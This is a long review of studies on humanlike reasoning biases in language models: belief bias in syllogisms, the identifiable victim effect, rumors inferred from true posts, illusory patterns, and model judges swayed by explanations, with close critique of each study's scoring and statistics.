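*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) compared people with five language models, all now old: Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote new problems so that none could have been in the models' training data.

The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models were usually right, and content had no statistically detectable effect on their accuracy, but an effect would have been hard to detect on such an easy task. The models were still less confident when the right answer contradicted common sense.

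Syllogisms were harder, and people and all five models did better on them when belief agreed with logic, mainly because they tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not those followed from the premises. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 answered mostly by content. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognized most valid arguments but also accepted a number of invalid ones.

These results depended partly on the scoring. The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers, after correcting for its general preference for one answer. Without the correction, several models labeled every syllogism valid. Such a model has a discriminability of 0 and would show no content effect, so the absence of a content effect does not show that a model reasons well. The models that varied their answers still showed the effect without the correction.

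The third task was Wason's selection task, in which people have to find the cards that could break a rule. Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess would succeed one time in six. Overall, people did no better than chance, even in a second group that was offered a bonus for correct answers. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, beat chance only when the rule described a realistic situation. Realistic rules also helped the models, clearly for three of them and marginally for the other two. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that people did much worse than the large models.

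People and models also made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentioned, like the A and the 3 in Wason's version. The models did this less often but more often chose a card to which the rule did not apply, like the D. Some models also did better on rules with made-up words than on arbitrary rules with real ones. These results are some evidence that the models had not simply copied human answers, although the models' pattern of errors changed somewhat with the scoring method.

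### Errors without belief

Language models can make humanlike mistakes even when no conclusion is more believable than another. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested four sizes of PaLM 2 on syllogisms about unrelated groups, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. They compared the models with 139 people who had done the same task in an earlier experiment. Each problem had two premises and offered eight possible conclusions, plus "nothing follows". The models wrote out some reasoning before answering.

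On the 27 forms of syllogism that have a valid conclusion, the best model was right about 75% of the time and the human participants about 50%. For the other 37 forms, the right answer is "nothing follows", which the models almost never gave. A model that got 75% of the 27 forms right and none of the 37 would score 32% overall. People were also reluctant to say that nothing follows, but much less so. Eisape and colleagues found that asking the question differently could get the models to give this answer, so the prompt was part of the problem.

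On some problems, people and models confidently chose the same wrong conclusion. Told that no artists are bakers and that all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. That doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists (the bakers) are not artists, but people gave that answer only 3% of the time. The three problems on which people were most confidently wrong also stood out in the models' results. Larger models were somewhat more prone to such errors than smaller ones. The order of the terms also influenced the models in the same direction as it did people, and slightly more strongly.

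Since these errors had nothing to do with belief, a researcher can't count every mistake about a believable argument as belief bias.

### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues isolated the influence of belief with 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises, with plausible and implausible conclusions for each. They summarized the results in one number, the content effect (CE):

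Δ for valid arguments = accuracy when the conclusion is plausible − accuracy when it is implausible

Δ for invalid arguments = accuracy when the conclusion is implausible − accuracy when it is plausible

CE = ½ (Δ for valid + Δ for invalid)

A CE of 0 means that plausibility made no difference on average, and a CE of 1 means that the model judged by plausibility alone. The researchers tested ten open models, including Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba. (The last number in such names is roughly the model's size, in billions of the internal numbers that training adjusts.) Each model answered once directly and once after a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. On the 384 syllogisms in the test set, the two Qwen models had these accuracies:

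| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.00% | 98.67% | 97.33% | 95.31% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.92% | 93.10% | 60.92% | 92.50% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.50% | 86.64% | 90.83% | 99.10% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.04% | 100.00% | 97.06% | 99.90% |
| CE | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

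For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, the difference in accuracy is 100.00 − 60.92 = 39.08 points for valid arguments and 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points for invalid ones. These average 34.81 points, a CE of 0.348. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its CE fell to 0.096. The same change reduced Qwen3-14B's CE from 0.213 to 0.014 (the accuracies in the table give 0.018, a negligible discrepancy). Across all ten models, CE was significantly lower with a chain of thought.

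By the same formula, the Plymouth students had a CE of about 0.39 to 0.65, depending on the experiment. So Qwen2.5-32B was somewhat less biased than the students even without writing anything out, although the two tests used different problems.

CE is the average amount by which a plausible conclusion raises the chance that the model will accept an argument. A model can therefore have a high CE because its criterion shifts, without being any worse at telling valid from invalid arguments. When answering directly, Qwen3-14B accepted 97% of valid arguments and 9% of invalid ones if the conclusion was plausible, and 61% and 3% if it was implausible. Its criterion was −0.3 for plausible conclusions and 0.8 for implausible ones, a large shift in the same direction as in people. But its d′ was 3.3 for plausible conclusions and 2.2 for implausible ones, so it was better at telling valid from invalid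 arguments when the conclusion was plausible. The better human reasoners showed the opposite pattern. The d′ comparison is rough because the 3% comes from only about three errors.

### Fourteen models compared

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh tested a wider range of models, including two of Google's larger closed ones. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each, one with made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. They measured belief bias as accuracy on the problems where belief and logic agreed minus accuracy on those where they conflicted.

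The largest gap was 46.9 percentage points, in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The gap was only 1.4 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and it was negative in two models, which did better when belief and logic conflicted. Six of the 14 models got more than 95% of the problems right, and none of those six had a gap above 8 points. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same verdict on an argument and on its version with made-up words 99.2% of the time.

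The large gaps are less trustworthy. Poddar and colleagues counted every conclusion with made-up words as unbelievable, so the four kinds of problem were very uneven in number. Their totals imply 18 valid and 20 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, against 58 valid and 64 invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions. A model that answered "invalid" to everything would get 64 of the 82 agreeing problems right but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones, a gap of 52 points. Bertolazzi's formula would give the same model a CE of 0, because it only compares arguments of the same validity.

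Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this. It accepted only 16% of valid arguments and about 2% of invalid ones. The last column below shows the gap that a model would have if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at the rates of the model named, but ignored their content:

| Model | Accuracy | Reported gap | Gap if content made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 46.9 | 42.9 |
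| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 | −24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Most of Llama 3.2 3B's gap, and apparently all of Qwen3-Next's, could come from a general tendency to reject arguments. Gemma 3 27B instead accepted too many. Its gap is negative but about 11 points higher than it would be if content made no difference, which suggests ordinary belief bias rather than a bias against believable conclusions.

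Poddar and colleagues asked models whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The answers of a model with perfect logic would match believability on 82 of the 160 problems, or 51%. The top models' answers matched it about 52% of the time. The researchers also concluded from this figure that these models struggle to judge whether a statement is believable, but it doesn't show any weakness.

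The study supports the conclusion that some models from 2025 had almost no belief bias on short syllogisms. Later models have little room to improve on a test like this, so it can no longer distinguish the best ones.

### Chains of thought that repeat the bias

Asking for a chain of thought made no significant difference in this study, but the prompt told models to think step by step and then to respond with exactly one word. Models without a separate place to reason could hardly follow both instructions.

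Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, let models write out their reasoning and found that the reasoning often repeated the bias toward believable conclusions. One problem had the premises that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, and the conclusion that no birds are cows. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because both premises would hold in a world where every cow was also a bird, as long as some other mammal was not. The model called the argument valid and explained that a bird can't be a cow "because a bird is not a mammal". It had relied on a real-world fact that neither premise contains, and the explanation made the result look like a deduction.

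Maraia and colleagues found this pattern across the problems where belief and logic conflicted, but written reasoning still helped on average. They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus its belief gap, so a model with perfect accuracy and no gap would score 100. Across six open models, the average score in English rose from 58.1 for direct answers to 72.0 with a chain of thought. The gain was small for Mistral-7B (30.2 to 34.3) and in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, where the average for the three models tested rose only from about 50 to 53.

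Maraia and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, which scored 72.3 with direct answers and 83.1 with a chain of thought. Bertolazzi's earlier figures, scored in the same way, give about 68 and 95. The direct-answer scores are close, but reasoning helped much less in the study by Maraia and colleagues. A likely explanation is that they told the models to conclude within a few sentences and cut them off at 512 tokens (words or word fragments), although the studies also used different sets of syllogisms. Qwen3 was trained to produce long chains of thought, and such a limit removes much of the benefit of that training.

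### The SemEval competition

In January 2026, research teams competed to build systems that judge syllogisms without being influenced by their content, as Task 11 of SemEval, a series of language processing competitions. In two of the task's four parts, systems only had to judge whether a syllogism was valid, in English or in 12 languages. In the other two, they also had to identify irrelevant premises that had been added. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The right answer is "invalid", although the conclusion is true.

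The organizers wanted to reward both accuracy and freedom from bias, so they combined the two, measured in percentage points:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a perfect system scores 100. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model partly on syllogisms with abstract placeholders instead of real subjects. It got about seven of the 191 problems wrong, for an accuracy of 96.34%, and had a CE of 2.15. The logarithm of 3.15 is 1.147, so its score was 96.34 / 2.147, or 44.86, less than half the available points.

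Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, who entered the contest themselves, showed that the score is far too sensitive for so small a test. SemEval's CE averages the sizes of four differences in accuracy and ignores their direction, so random differences add up instead of canceling out. If an unbiased system has a probability a of getting each problem right, and there are N problems of each kind, its expected CE is approximately

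200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

The test had about 48 problems of each kind. An unbiased system with 98% accuracy would therefore have an expected content effect of about 2.3, which would lower its score to about 45. A single error would cut a perfect score to about 58. Even with 1,000 problems, one error would lower the score by more than 15 points. When Kartáč and colleagues compared the actual entries in the basic English part with simulated unbiased systems, only four had a content effect that chance could not easily explain.

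SemEval's CE also differs from Bertolazzi's in that only two of its four differences are between plausible and implausible conclusions. The other two are between valid and invalid arguments, so a general bias toward answering "invalid" raises CE even when plausibility has little effect. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, tried a system that translated each syllogism into formal logic and used a symbolic solver to judge its validity. Translation errors made the system reject about half of the valid arguments, and its CE was 26.28 even though plausibility changed its accuracy by less than 4 points.

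This noise makes some surprising results hard to interpret. Akinfaderin and Diallo found that adding step-by-step reasoning to the worked examples in a prompt raised the CE of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 3.83 to 10.11, which seems to contradict the finding that written reasoning reduces the bias. But they used only 200 syllogisms, and with that many, an unbiased model with 85% accuracy would have an expected CE of nearly 6. The increase may be real, but it is weaker evidence than Bertolazzi's results from ten models.

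Mistakes in the data matter more as systems get better. Kartáč and colleagues examined the 21 errors that their own system made on 500 training problems, and found that the official answer was wrong in ten of them. In one, the premises were that every animal is flightless and that every bird is an animal, and the conclusion was that there are no birds that are not flightless. The argument is valid, but it was labelled invalid. The test set seemed free of such mistakes, but it contained ambiguous wording, such as "it is not true that any flower is a plant", which could mean that some flowers are not plants or that none are.

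Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 in the basic English part by reducing each syllogism to its form and checking it against a table of the 24 valid forms. This method is effective at removing the influence of content, but it works only because so few forms are valid.

### What syllogisms leave out

In everyday reasoning, the form of the evidence rarely settles the answer. The earlier argument was that all mammals walk and whales are mammals, so whales walk. In a logic test, the right response is to accept that the conclusion follows. Outside one, a reader who knows that whales don't walk should conclude that the first premise is false. Using a belief to reject a bad premise is sound reasoning, but someone with that habit might also call the argument invalid.

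Lampinen and colleagues suggest that content effects could arise because relying on content usually helps both people and models. People mostly reason about familiar situations, in which the believable conclusion is usually right, and models mostly predict text that describes such situations. They also suggest that models may instead learn the errors directly from people's writing. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right.

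The premises of an invalid argument can also be evidence for its conclusion. If all flowers need water and roses are flowers, roses are certain to need water. If there were an 80% chance that they would need it as something other than flowers, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the fact that roses need water would slightly raise the probability that they are flowers. The fact that mice need oxygen supports the claim that they are insects in the same weak way, but that claim starts from odds close to zero. A sensible person would therefore believe the first conclusion and not the second, even though the arguments have the same form and a logic test requires the same answer to both.

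## Experiments that give models stories, anecdotes and scattered reports

Besides testing language models on syllogisms with believable or absurd conclusions, researchers have given them the kinds of stories and reports that sway people in everyday life, such as an appeal for a starving child or a series of posts about an unfolding attack.

### One child or millions

People sometimes give more help to one person described in detail than to a large group described by statistics. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested for it in 16 models over 51,955 trials. In the basic version, the prompt told a model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole-dollar part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some prompts then described a child such as Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl in Mali who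 might starve. Others gave figures for food shortages in several African countries, including more than three million affected children in Malawi. Raiyan adapted both texts from a 2007 experiment on people by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic.

On average, the models gave $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the group, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis estimated the effect in people at 0.10 for a single victim. A large 2023 replication found no effect in people when the donations were hypothetical, as the models' were.

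Individual models differed far more than the average suggests. The last two columns of the table split the results by temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words:

| Model | To the child | To the group | d | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, with post-training | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
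| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

GPT-5.2 favored the child at one temperature and the group at the other, and GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse, so it is hard to call either result a settled trait of the model. The overall figure is also uncertain. Raiyan's breakdown gives an average effect of 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.10 at temperature 0.7, and about three-quarters of the trials used the higher setting. Weighting by trials gives roughly 0.13, close to the human figure. Nearly every model's average donation in the breakdown is an exact multiple of 20 cents, which would happen if a model always gave the same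 answer to each of five texts. The thousands of trials therefore probably contain far fewer independent observations.

Raiyan concluded that post-training amplifies the effect, based mainly on a comparison of two versions of LLaMA 3 70B. The version trained only to predict text had a d of 0.47, and the version with post-training had a d of 1.38. But the gaps in dollars were almost the same, at 86 and 99 cents. The post-trained version's d was much larger because its answers varied less. It gave the child the full $5 every time, so the $5 limit may have hidden a larger gap. Results from the smaller LLaMA 3 models are inconclusive, because one often failed to answer in the required format and the other gave $5 to everybody.

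The evidence about reasoning is just as mixed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to produce long chains of thought), gave slightly more to the group, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, gave more to the child. But GPT-OSS-120B, also a reasoning model, had one of the largest effects in the study.

Raiyan also varied the prompt. With no request for reasoning, d was 0.15. It rose to 0.41 when Raiyan asked models to think step by step about the situation and the most effective use of the money, and to 0.28 when he asked them to think about the victims' feelings. When he asked them to consider lives saved per dollar, d fell to −0.05, mostly because the models gave more to the group. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic step in a chain of thought encourages the next, but did not check this against what the models wrote. He also told models to reason first and then reply in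 a fixed format that began with the donation and ended with the explanation. A model that followed the format and had no separate place to reason chose the amount before giving any reasons, so the wording of the request must have caused the difference in its donations.

A name alone did not make the models more generous. In a version about medical treatment, adding a child's age to a bare description raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding her sex, name and home town brought it back down to $3.27. A full description of Rokia, which mentioned her braids and her younger brother, raised it to $3.62. With this much detail, the number of children hardly mattered, and the models gave $3.60 for one child and $3.59 for eight children who were each described.

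### Generosity and belief

Giving more to one child shows a preference, not necessarily a mistaken belief. A model could correctly estimate how many children are hungry in Malawi and still give more to Rokia. The text about her also included a promise that the gift would change her life for the better, but the figures had no such promise, so a donor could reasonably expect the money to do more for her.

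The models came closest to an error when the prompt called it irrational to favor identifiable victims and told them to put resources where they would do the most good. They still gave more to the child (d = 0.27), but each prompt contained only one of the two appeals, so the models weren't choosing between them. When models saw both appeals and had to divide the $5, they gave an average of $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to a general fund, and kept the rest. Even this is an error only if a dollar does more good in the general fund, and the prompts contained no information about that.

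*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of features in news articles that might bias readers, counts an account of one victim as a trigger for bias if it is there to motivate a claim and the article omits or plays down the overall figures, but not if the article also gives those figures. To find out whether a model had made a mistake after reading an article with such a trigger, a researcher would have to ask it for an estimate, such as how many children a disease kills.

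### Rumors built from true posts

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, asked models what they believed. They used Twitter material about six public events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. For each of 1,090 rumors, an automated procedure turned some of this material into a short feed of posts. Each post agreed with the record of the event, and no post stated the rumor as fact, but together the posts suggested it. A model first read the feed without knowing the rumor and reported what it concluded and how confident it was. It then saw the rumor and judged whether the feed supported it.

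Fourteen models did this five times for each rumor, and twelve of them accepted the rumor more than 65% of the time. The average acceptance rate was 74.4% for the closed models and 70.3% for the open ones. None of the fourteen was among the strongest models available when the study appeared. The newest OpenAI model was GPT-4.1, and the Claude models were all from the small Haiku line.

The results also depended heavily on how the feeds were written. When a single prompt produced the feeds about Charlie Hebdo, models accepted 26.8% of the rumors, compared with 77.0% for the full procedure.

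Hu and colleagues use the term "narrative overfitting" for a failure in which a model connects true reports into a story and then treats the connection as something the reports established. One false rumor was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The gunmen actually killed him as they escaped, after murdering people in the magazine's office. The seven posts given to the model placed Merabet at the scene around the start of the attack, mentioned a hashtag in his honor and later reported his death. The model accepted the rumor in all five runs, explaining that the timeline suggested an early encounter. But no post gave the order in which people died. The model had treated Merabet's early appearance in the account as evidence that he died first.

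The posts were some evidence for the rumor. Twelve people died in the attack, and a reader who knows that Merabet was one of them might start by giving each the same chance of having died first. The odds for Merabet are then 1 to 11. Suppose posts placing him at the start of the attack are three times as probable if he was the first victim as if he was not. The odds become 3 to 11, or a probability of about 21%. So the posts should make the rumor more believable, but it is still probably false.

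This complicates the scoring, because a likelihood ratio of 3 is some support. Models had to judge whether the feed supported the rumor, and some "yes" answers may not have meant that the rumor was probably true, although the recorded verdicts were "true" or "false".

In some cases, accepting the rumor hardly looks like an error. One rumor was that a Germanwings plane had vanished from radar at 9:39, and the feed had reported the disappearance with a timestamp of 9:39. The study used the label "rumor" for unverified claims as well as false ones, so a rumor could be true. For example, models accepted the rumor that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, which was true. The acceptance rates therefore measure, at most, how often models accepted a claim that the posts had not established, not how often they came to believe something false.

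All 1,090 claims were rumors, so the rates also don't show whether models can tell supported claims from unsupported ones. In a separate test, described below, three models accepted between 96% and 100% of claims that their posts established. A judge who accepts 98% of supported claims and 70% of unsupported ones has a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about −1.3, which means the judge distinguishes the two fairly well but accepts claims much too readily. These figures are only a rough guide to the models because the two tests used different material.

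### Votes and reviews

Taking the majority answer from repeated runs did not prevent models from accepting most rumors. Hu and colleagues counted a rumor as accepted if at least three of a model's five runs accepted it, and acceptance was still between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models. They also gave the feed and all five reports to a language model acting as judge, which made the final decision and accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumors.

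The vote had little chance of working. All five runs came from one model reading one feed, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Independence alone would not have helped, because voting corrects errors only when each voter is right more often than not. If five independent voters each have a 70% chance of accepting an unsupported claim, the majority will accept it 84% of the time.

The judge had a better opportunity because it could check the reports against the posts. But it was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was also one of the 14 models being tested, so it may have accepted the same connections. A stronger or unrelated judge might do better.

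High confidence did not stop models from accepting the rumor. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half the runs reported a confidence of 0.8 or more in what the model had concluded before seeing the rumor, and then accepted the rumor. That earlier conclusion may have been more modest than the rumor.

### Deleting the most influential post

Hu and colleagues then looked for the posts responsible. They used 223 misleading feeds about 37 rumors, and six open models for which they could calculate the exact probability of the answer "true". They showed a model each post alone and measured how much it raised or lowered the odds of "true" compared with no posts. Then they deleted the post that raised the odds most from the full feed and, for comparison, deleted one of the other posts at random instead.

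Deleting the most influential post changed the verdict from "true" to "false" in 15.5% of the feeds, averaged over the six models, while deleting a random post did so in 4.8%. On average, the odds of a "true" verdict were about one-fifteenth as high after deleting the most influential post as after deleting a random one. So a post that sways a model when read alone also tends to affect its verdict on the whole story. These percentages may not hold for other feeds, because the researchers chose feeds that had already misled a reference model.

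In most feeds the verdict did not change. When the researchers took influential posts and inserted them into 349 ordinary feeds about the same events, belief in the rumor rose with some models and fell with others, and the average change was close to zero.

One post in a feed can have an unusually strong effect without the feed being misleading, because good evidence has strong effects too. If a feed about delayed flights includes an official notice that the airport has closed, deleting the notice should make a reader much less sure of the closure.

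Hu and colleagues tested this in small invented worlds where they knew every fact, such as the order of events or where things were. They used the same procedure to write narratives whose posts established the claim and narratives whose posts did not. For each narrative, they measured how much the effect on the model varied from post to post. Misleading feeds had scored higher than ordinary reporting on this measure, so it looked like a possible warning sign.

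The well-supported narratives produced the same pattern. With one model, Qwen3-8B, they usually scored higher than the misleading ones. The researchers set a threshold that only the top tenth of plain, unconnected fragments exceeded, and 81% to 100% of the supported narratives exceeded it. The measure could separate narratives from plain fragments, but not good evidence from bad. Finding an error requires comparing a post's influence with the support it gives the claim, and Hu and colleagues went on to build a monitor that checks for direct support.

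### Patterns in coincidences

In the rumor experiment, someone arranged the posts to suggest a particular conclusion. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether models also see connections when nobody steers them toward any. They gave nine models three tasks, and also gave each task to about 100 people.

In the first task, participants read 26 statements about members of one community (18 describing good behavior and 8 bad) and 13 about members of another (9 good and 4 bad), so the proportion of good behavior was the same in both. They then chose a teammate from one of the two communities. The second task was similar, but participants read good and bad news about two companies and chose which to invest in. In the third, they read two stories containing suspicious coincidences and rated how likely the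 events were to be connected on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

| | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rating of the connection | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues treated an even split as the unbiased result for the two choices. That is doubtful, because more information about a group is a reason to be more confident in it. A simple Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every rate of good behavior as equally likely gives a 67.9% chance that the larger community's next act will be good and a 66.7% chance for the smaller one. Someone who always took the better bet would choose the larger community every time, so a forced choice can make this tiny advantage look like a strong bias.

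One control avoids part of the problem by giving the larger community a slightly worse record, with 16 good acts out of 24 against 9 out of 13. The same estimate favors the smaller community by 66.7% to 65.4%, but the four models in this test chose it only 22% to 35% of the time. This is better evidence that the models preferred whatever they had read more about, though the difference is so small that a reader who expected most communities to be about average could defend choosing the larger one. When both communities had the same number of statements, the models usually preferred the one with the better record, so they weren't ignoring proportions.

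The third task is closer to the rumor experiment. One story involved a surge in a coworker's emails and a promotion decision, and the other involved visits by business owners and their pricing decisions. Mai and colleagues wrote two more versions of each. In one, the decisions came before the emails and the visits, which counted against a connection. In the other, records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee and that the owners had agreed to raise prices during their stay.

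| | Evidence against a connection | Ambiguous evidence | Direct evidence for a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models placed the versions in the right order by strength of evidence. But three of them put the ambiguous version about four-fifths of the way from contrary evidence to direct evidence, while Qwen2.5-14B put it about halfway. For those three, replacing suspicious timing with documentary proof made surprisingly little difference.

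The right rating is harder to determine. Suspicious timing is some evidence of a connection, because a surge of emails before a decision is more likely if the sender was trying to influence it. A rating a little above "uncertain" may therefore be correct. Whatever the right rating is, most of the models saw a stronger connection than people did in the same stories, though this doesn't prove that the people were right.

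Asking for a chain of thought lowered the models' average rating from 24% to 11% above the human average. In the rumor experiment, the same request made two small models accept more rumors, and in Raiyan's it increased the preference for the single child. Written reasoning helped more consistently with syllogisms, perhaps because they have a definite procedure for checking whether a conclusion follows. With an ambiguous story, a model that keeps reasoning may test the connection or just elaborate on it.

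### Anecdotes against statistics

None of these experiments set an anecdote against a statistic that already accounted for it. The headache experiment did this with the story of Jamie, whom the treatment had failed to help, but nobody appears to have published a similar test on language models. A researcher could easily run one by giving a model the result for all 1,000 patients, with or without Jamie's story, and asking how effective the treatment is. The story should not change the answer, because the result already includes Jamie.

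The nearest evidence suggests that models may be more easily misled by numbers than by personal stories. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) had six models weigh claims from competing sources. Adding a sound description of methods, together with statistics, turned the weakest source into the most influential. Impossible statistics, which should have added nothing or lowered the source's credibility, had about 74% of the extra influence of valid ones. The models could criticize statistics when asked to review those in a single claim, but they found fault every time, even with valid claims. Precise figures seem to have made a source convincing whether or not they made sense, much as Jamie's frustration made a single failure convincing.

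*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays by models drew more on statistics and logic than people's essays, which drew more on personal experience. This is only indirect evidence of what persuades models, since they may not be persuaded by the same kinds of support they use in their writing.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a test in which false medical claims fooled 20 models less often in social media conversations than in realistic discharge notes from doctors. A doctor's note has more authority than a conversation between strangers, which could explain the whole difference, so the result doesn't show that models discount the personal stories people often tell on social media. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varies the source of a claim, such as an anonymous Reddit user, separately from the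 kind of evidence behind it. A similar design could show how much of an anecdote's effect on a model comes from the story and how much from the person telling it.

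## Experiments in which models judge explanations and arguments

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, and legal scholars have proposed using models to help decide cases. A language model in either role is a model judge. The answers it grades usually come with explanations, and the legal cases with arguments. An explanation can help a judge check an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer look right.

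### The same answer with and without an explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read both images and text as judges. Each judge was given an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The images included medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the 180 answers, of which 96 were wrong. For each image, question and answer, the researchers changed only the explanation.

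For the plain version, GPT-5.4 mini received the answer and wrote an ordinary justification of 80 to 100 words. In one, it wrote that Pakistan's line was lowest at the right-hand end of a chart of national incomes and Ethiopia's was just above it, so Ethiopia was second lowest. Other explanations were the model's original chain of thought. For the persuasive ones, the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, which included storytelling, testimonials, flattery and threats. The two controls were an empty explanation that would fit any image and a mismatched one taken from a different question.

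| | None | Plain | Chain of thought | Persuasive | Empty | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% | 45.5% | 74.5% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% | 25.1% | 54.0% |
| Change in criterion (c) | | −0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39 | +0.08 | +0.95 |
| Change in discriminability (d′) | | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

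Model judges rejected wrong answers less often when they saw an explanation. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain explanation and by 12.5 with a deliberately persuasive one. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers. They had become more willing to accept answers in general, with no clear change in their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues call this effect plausibility capture. Trippas and colleagues found much the same pattern in people judging syllogisms with believable conclusions.

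The finding about d′ is less certain than the one about the criterion. For plain explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the average change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26. This is wide relative to the initial d′, which is only about 0.5 based on the judges' average rejection rates.

The problem had little effect on overall accuracy, which fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, depending on the kind of explanation. On average, a plain explanation led a judge to accept about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but also 9 more of the 84 correct ones, a net loss of 3 correct judgments in 180.

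The judges had no good reason to become more lenient. GPT-5.4 mini would write a plain justification for any answer it received, so the presence of one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The details might have helped a judge find the right part of the image, but then d′ should have risen. The judges were already too lenient without explanations, accepting about two-thirds of the answers when only 47% were correct. With plain explanations, they accepted 78%. A developer who used these judges to score GPT-5.4 mini would have overrated it, and more so when its answers came with explanations.

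The average of 12.7 points comes almost entirely from the eight open models, which had at most 32 billion parameters. Plain explanations reduced the share of wrong answers these models rejected from 46% to 25%. For the six closed models, from Google and OpenAI, the share fell only from 37% to 36%, because increases in two of them nearly canceled the decreases in the other four. The researchers also set every closed model to its lowest level of reasoning. In a separate test, they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, and explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

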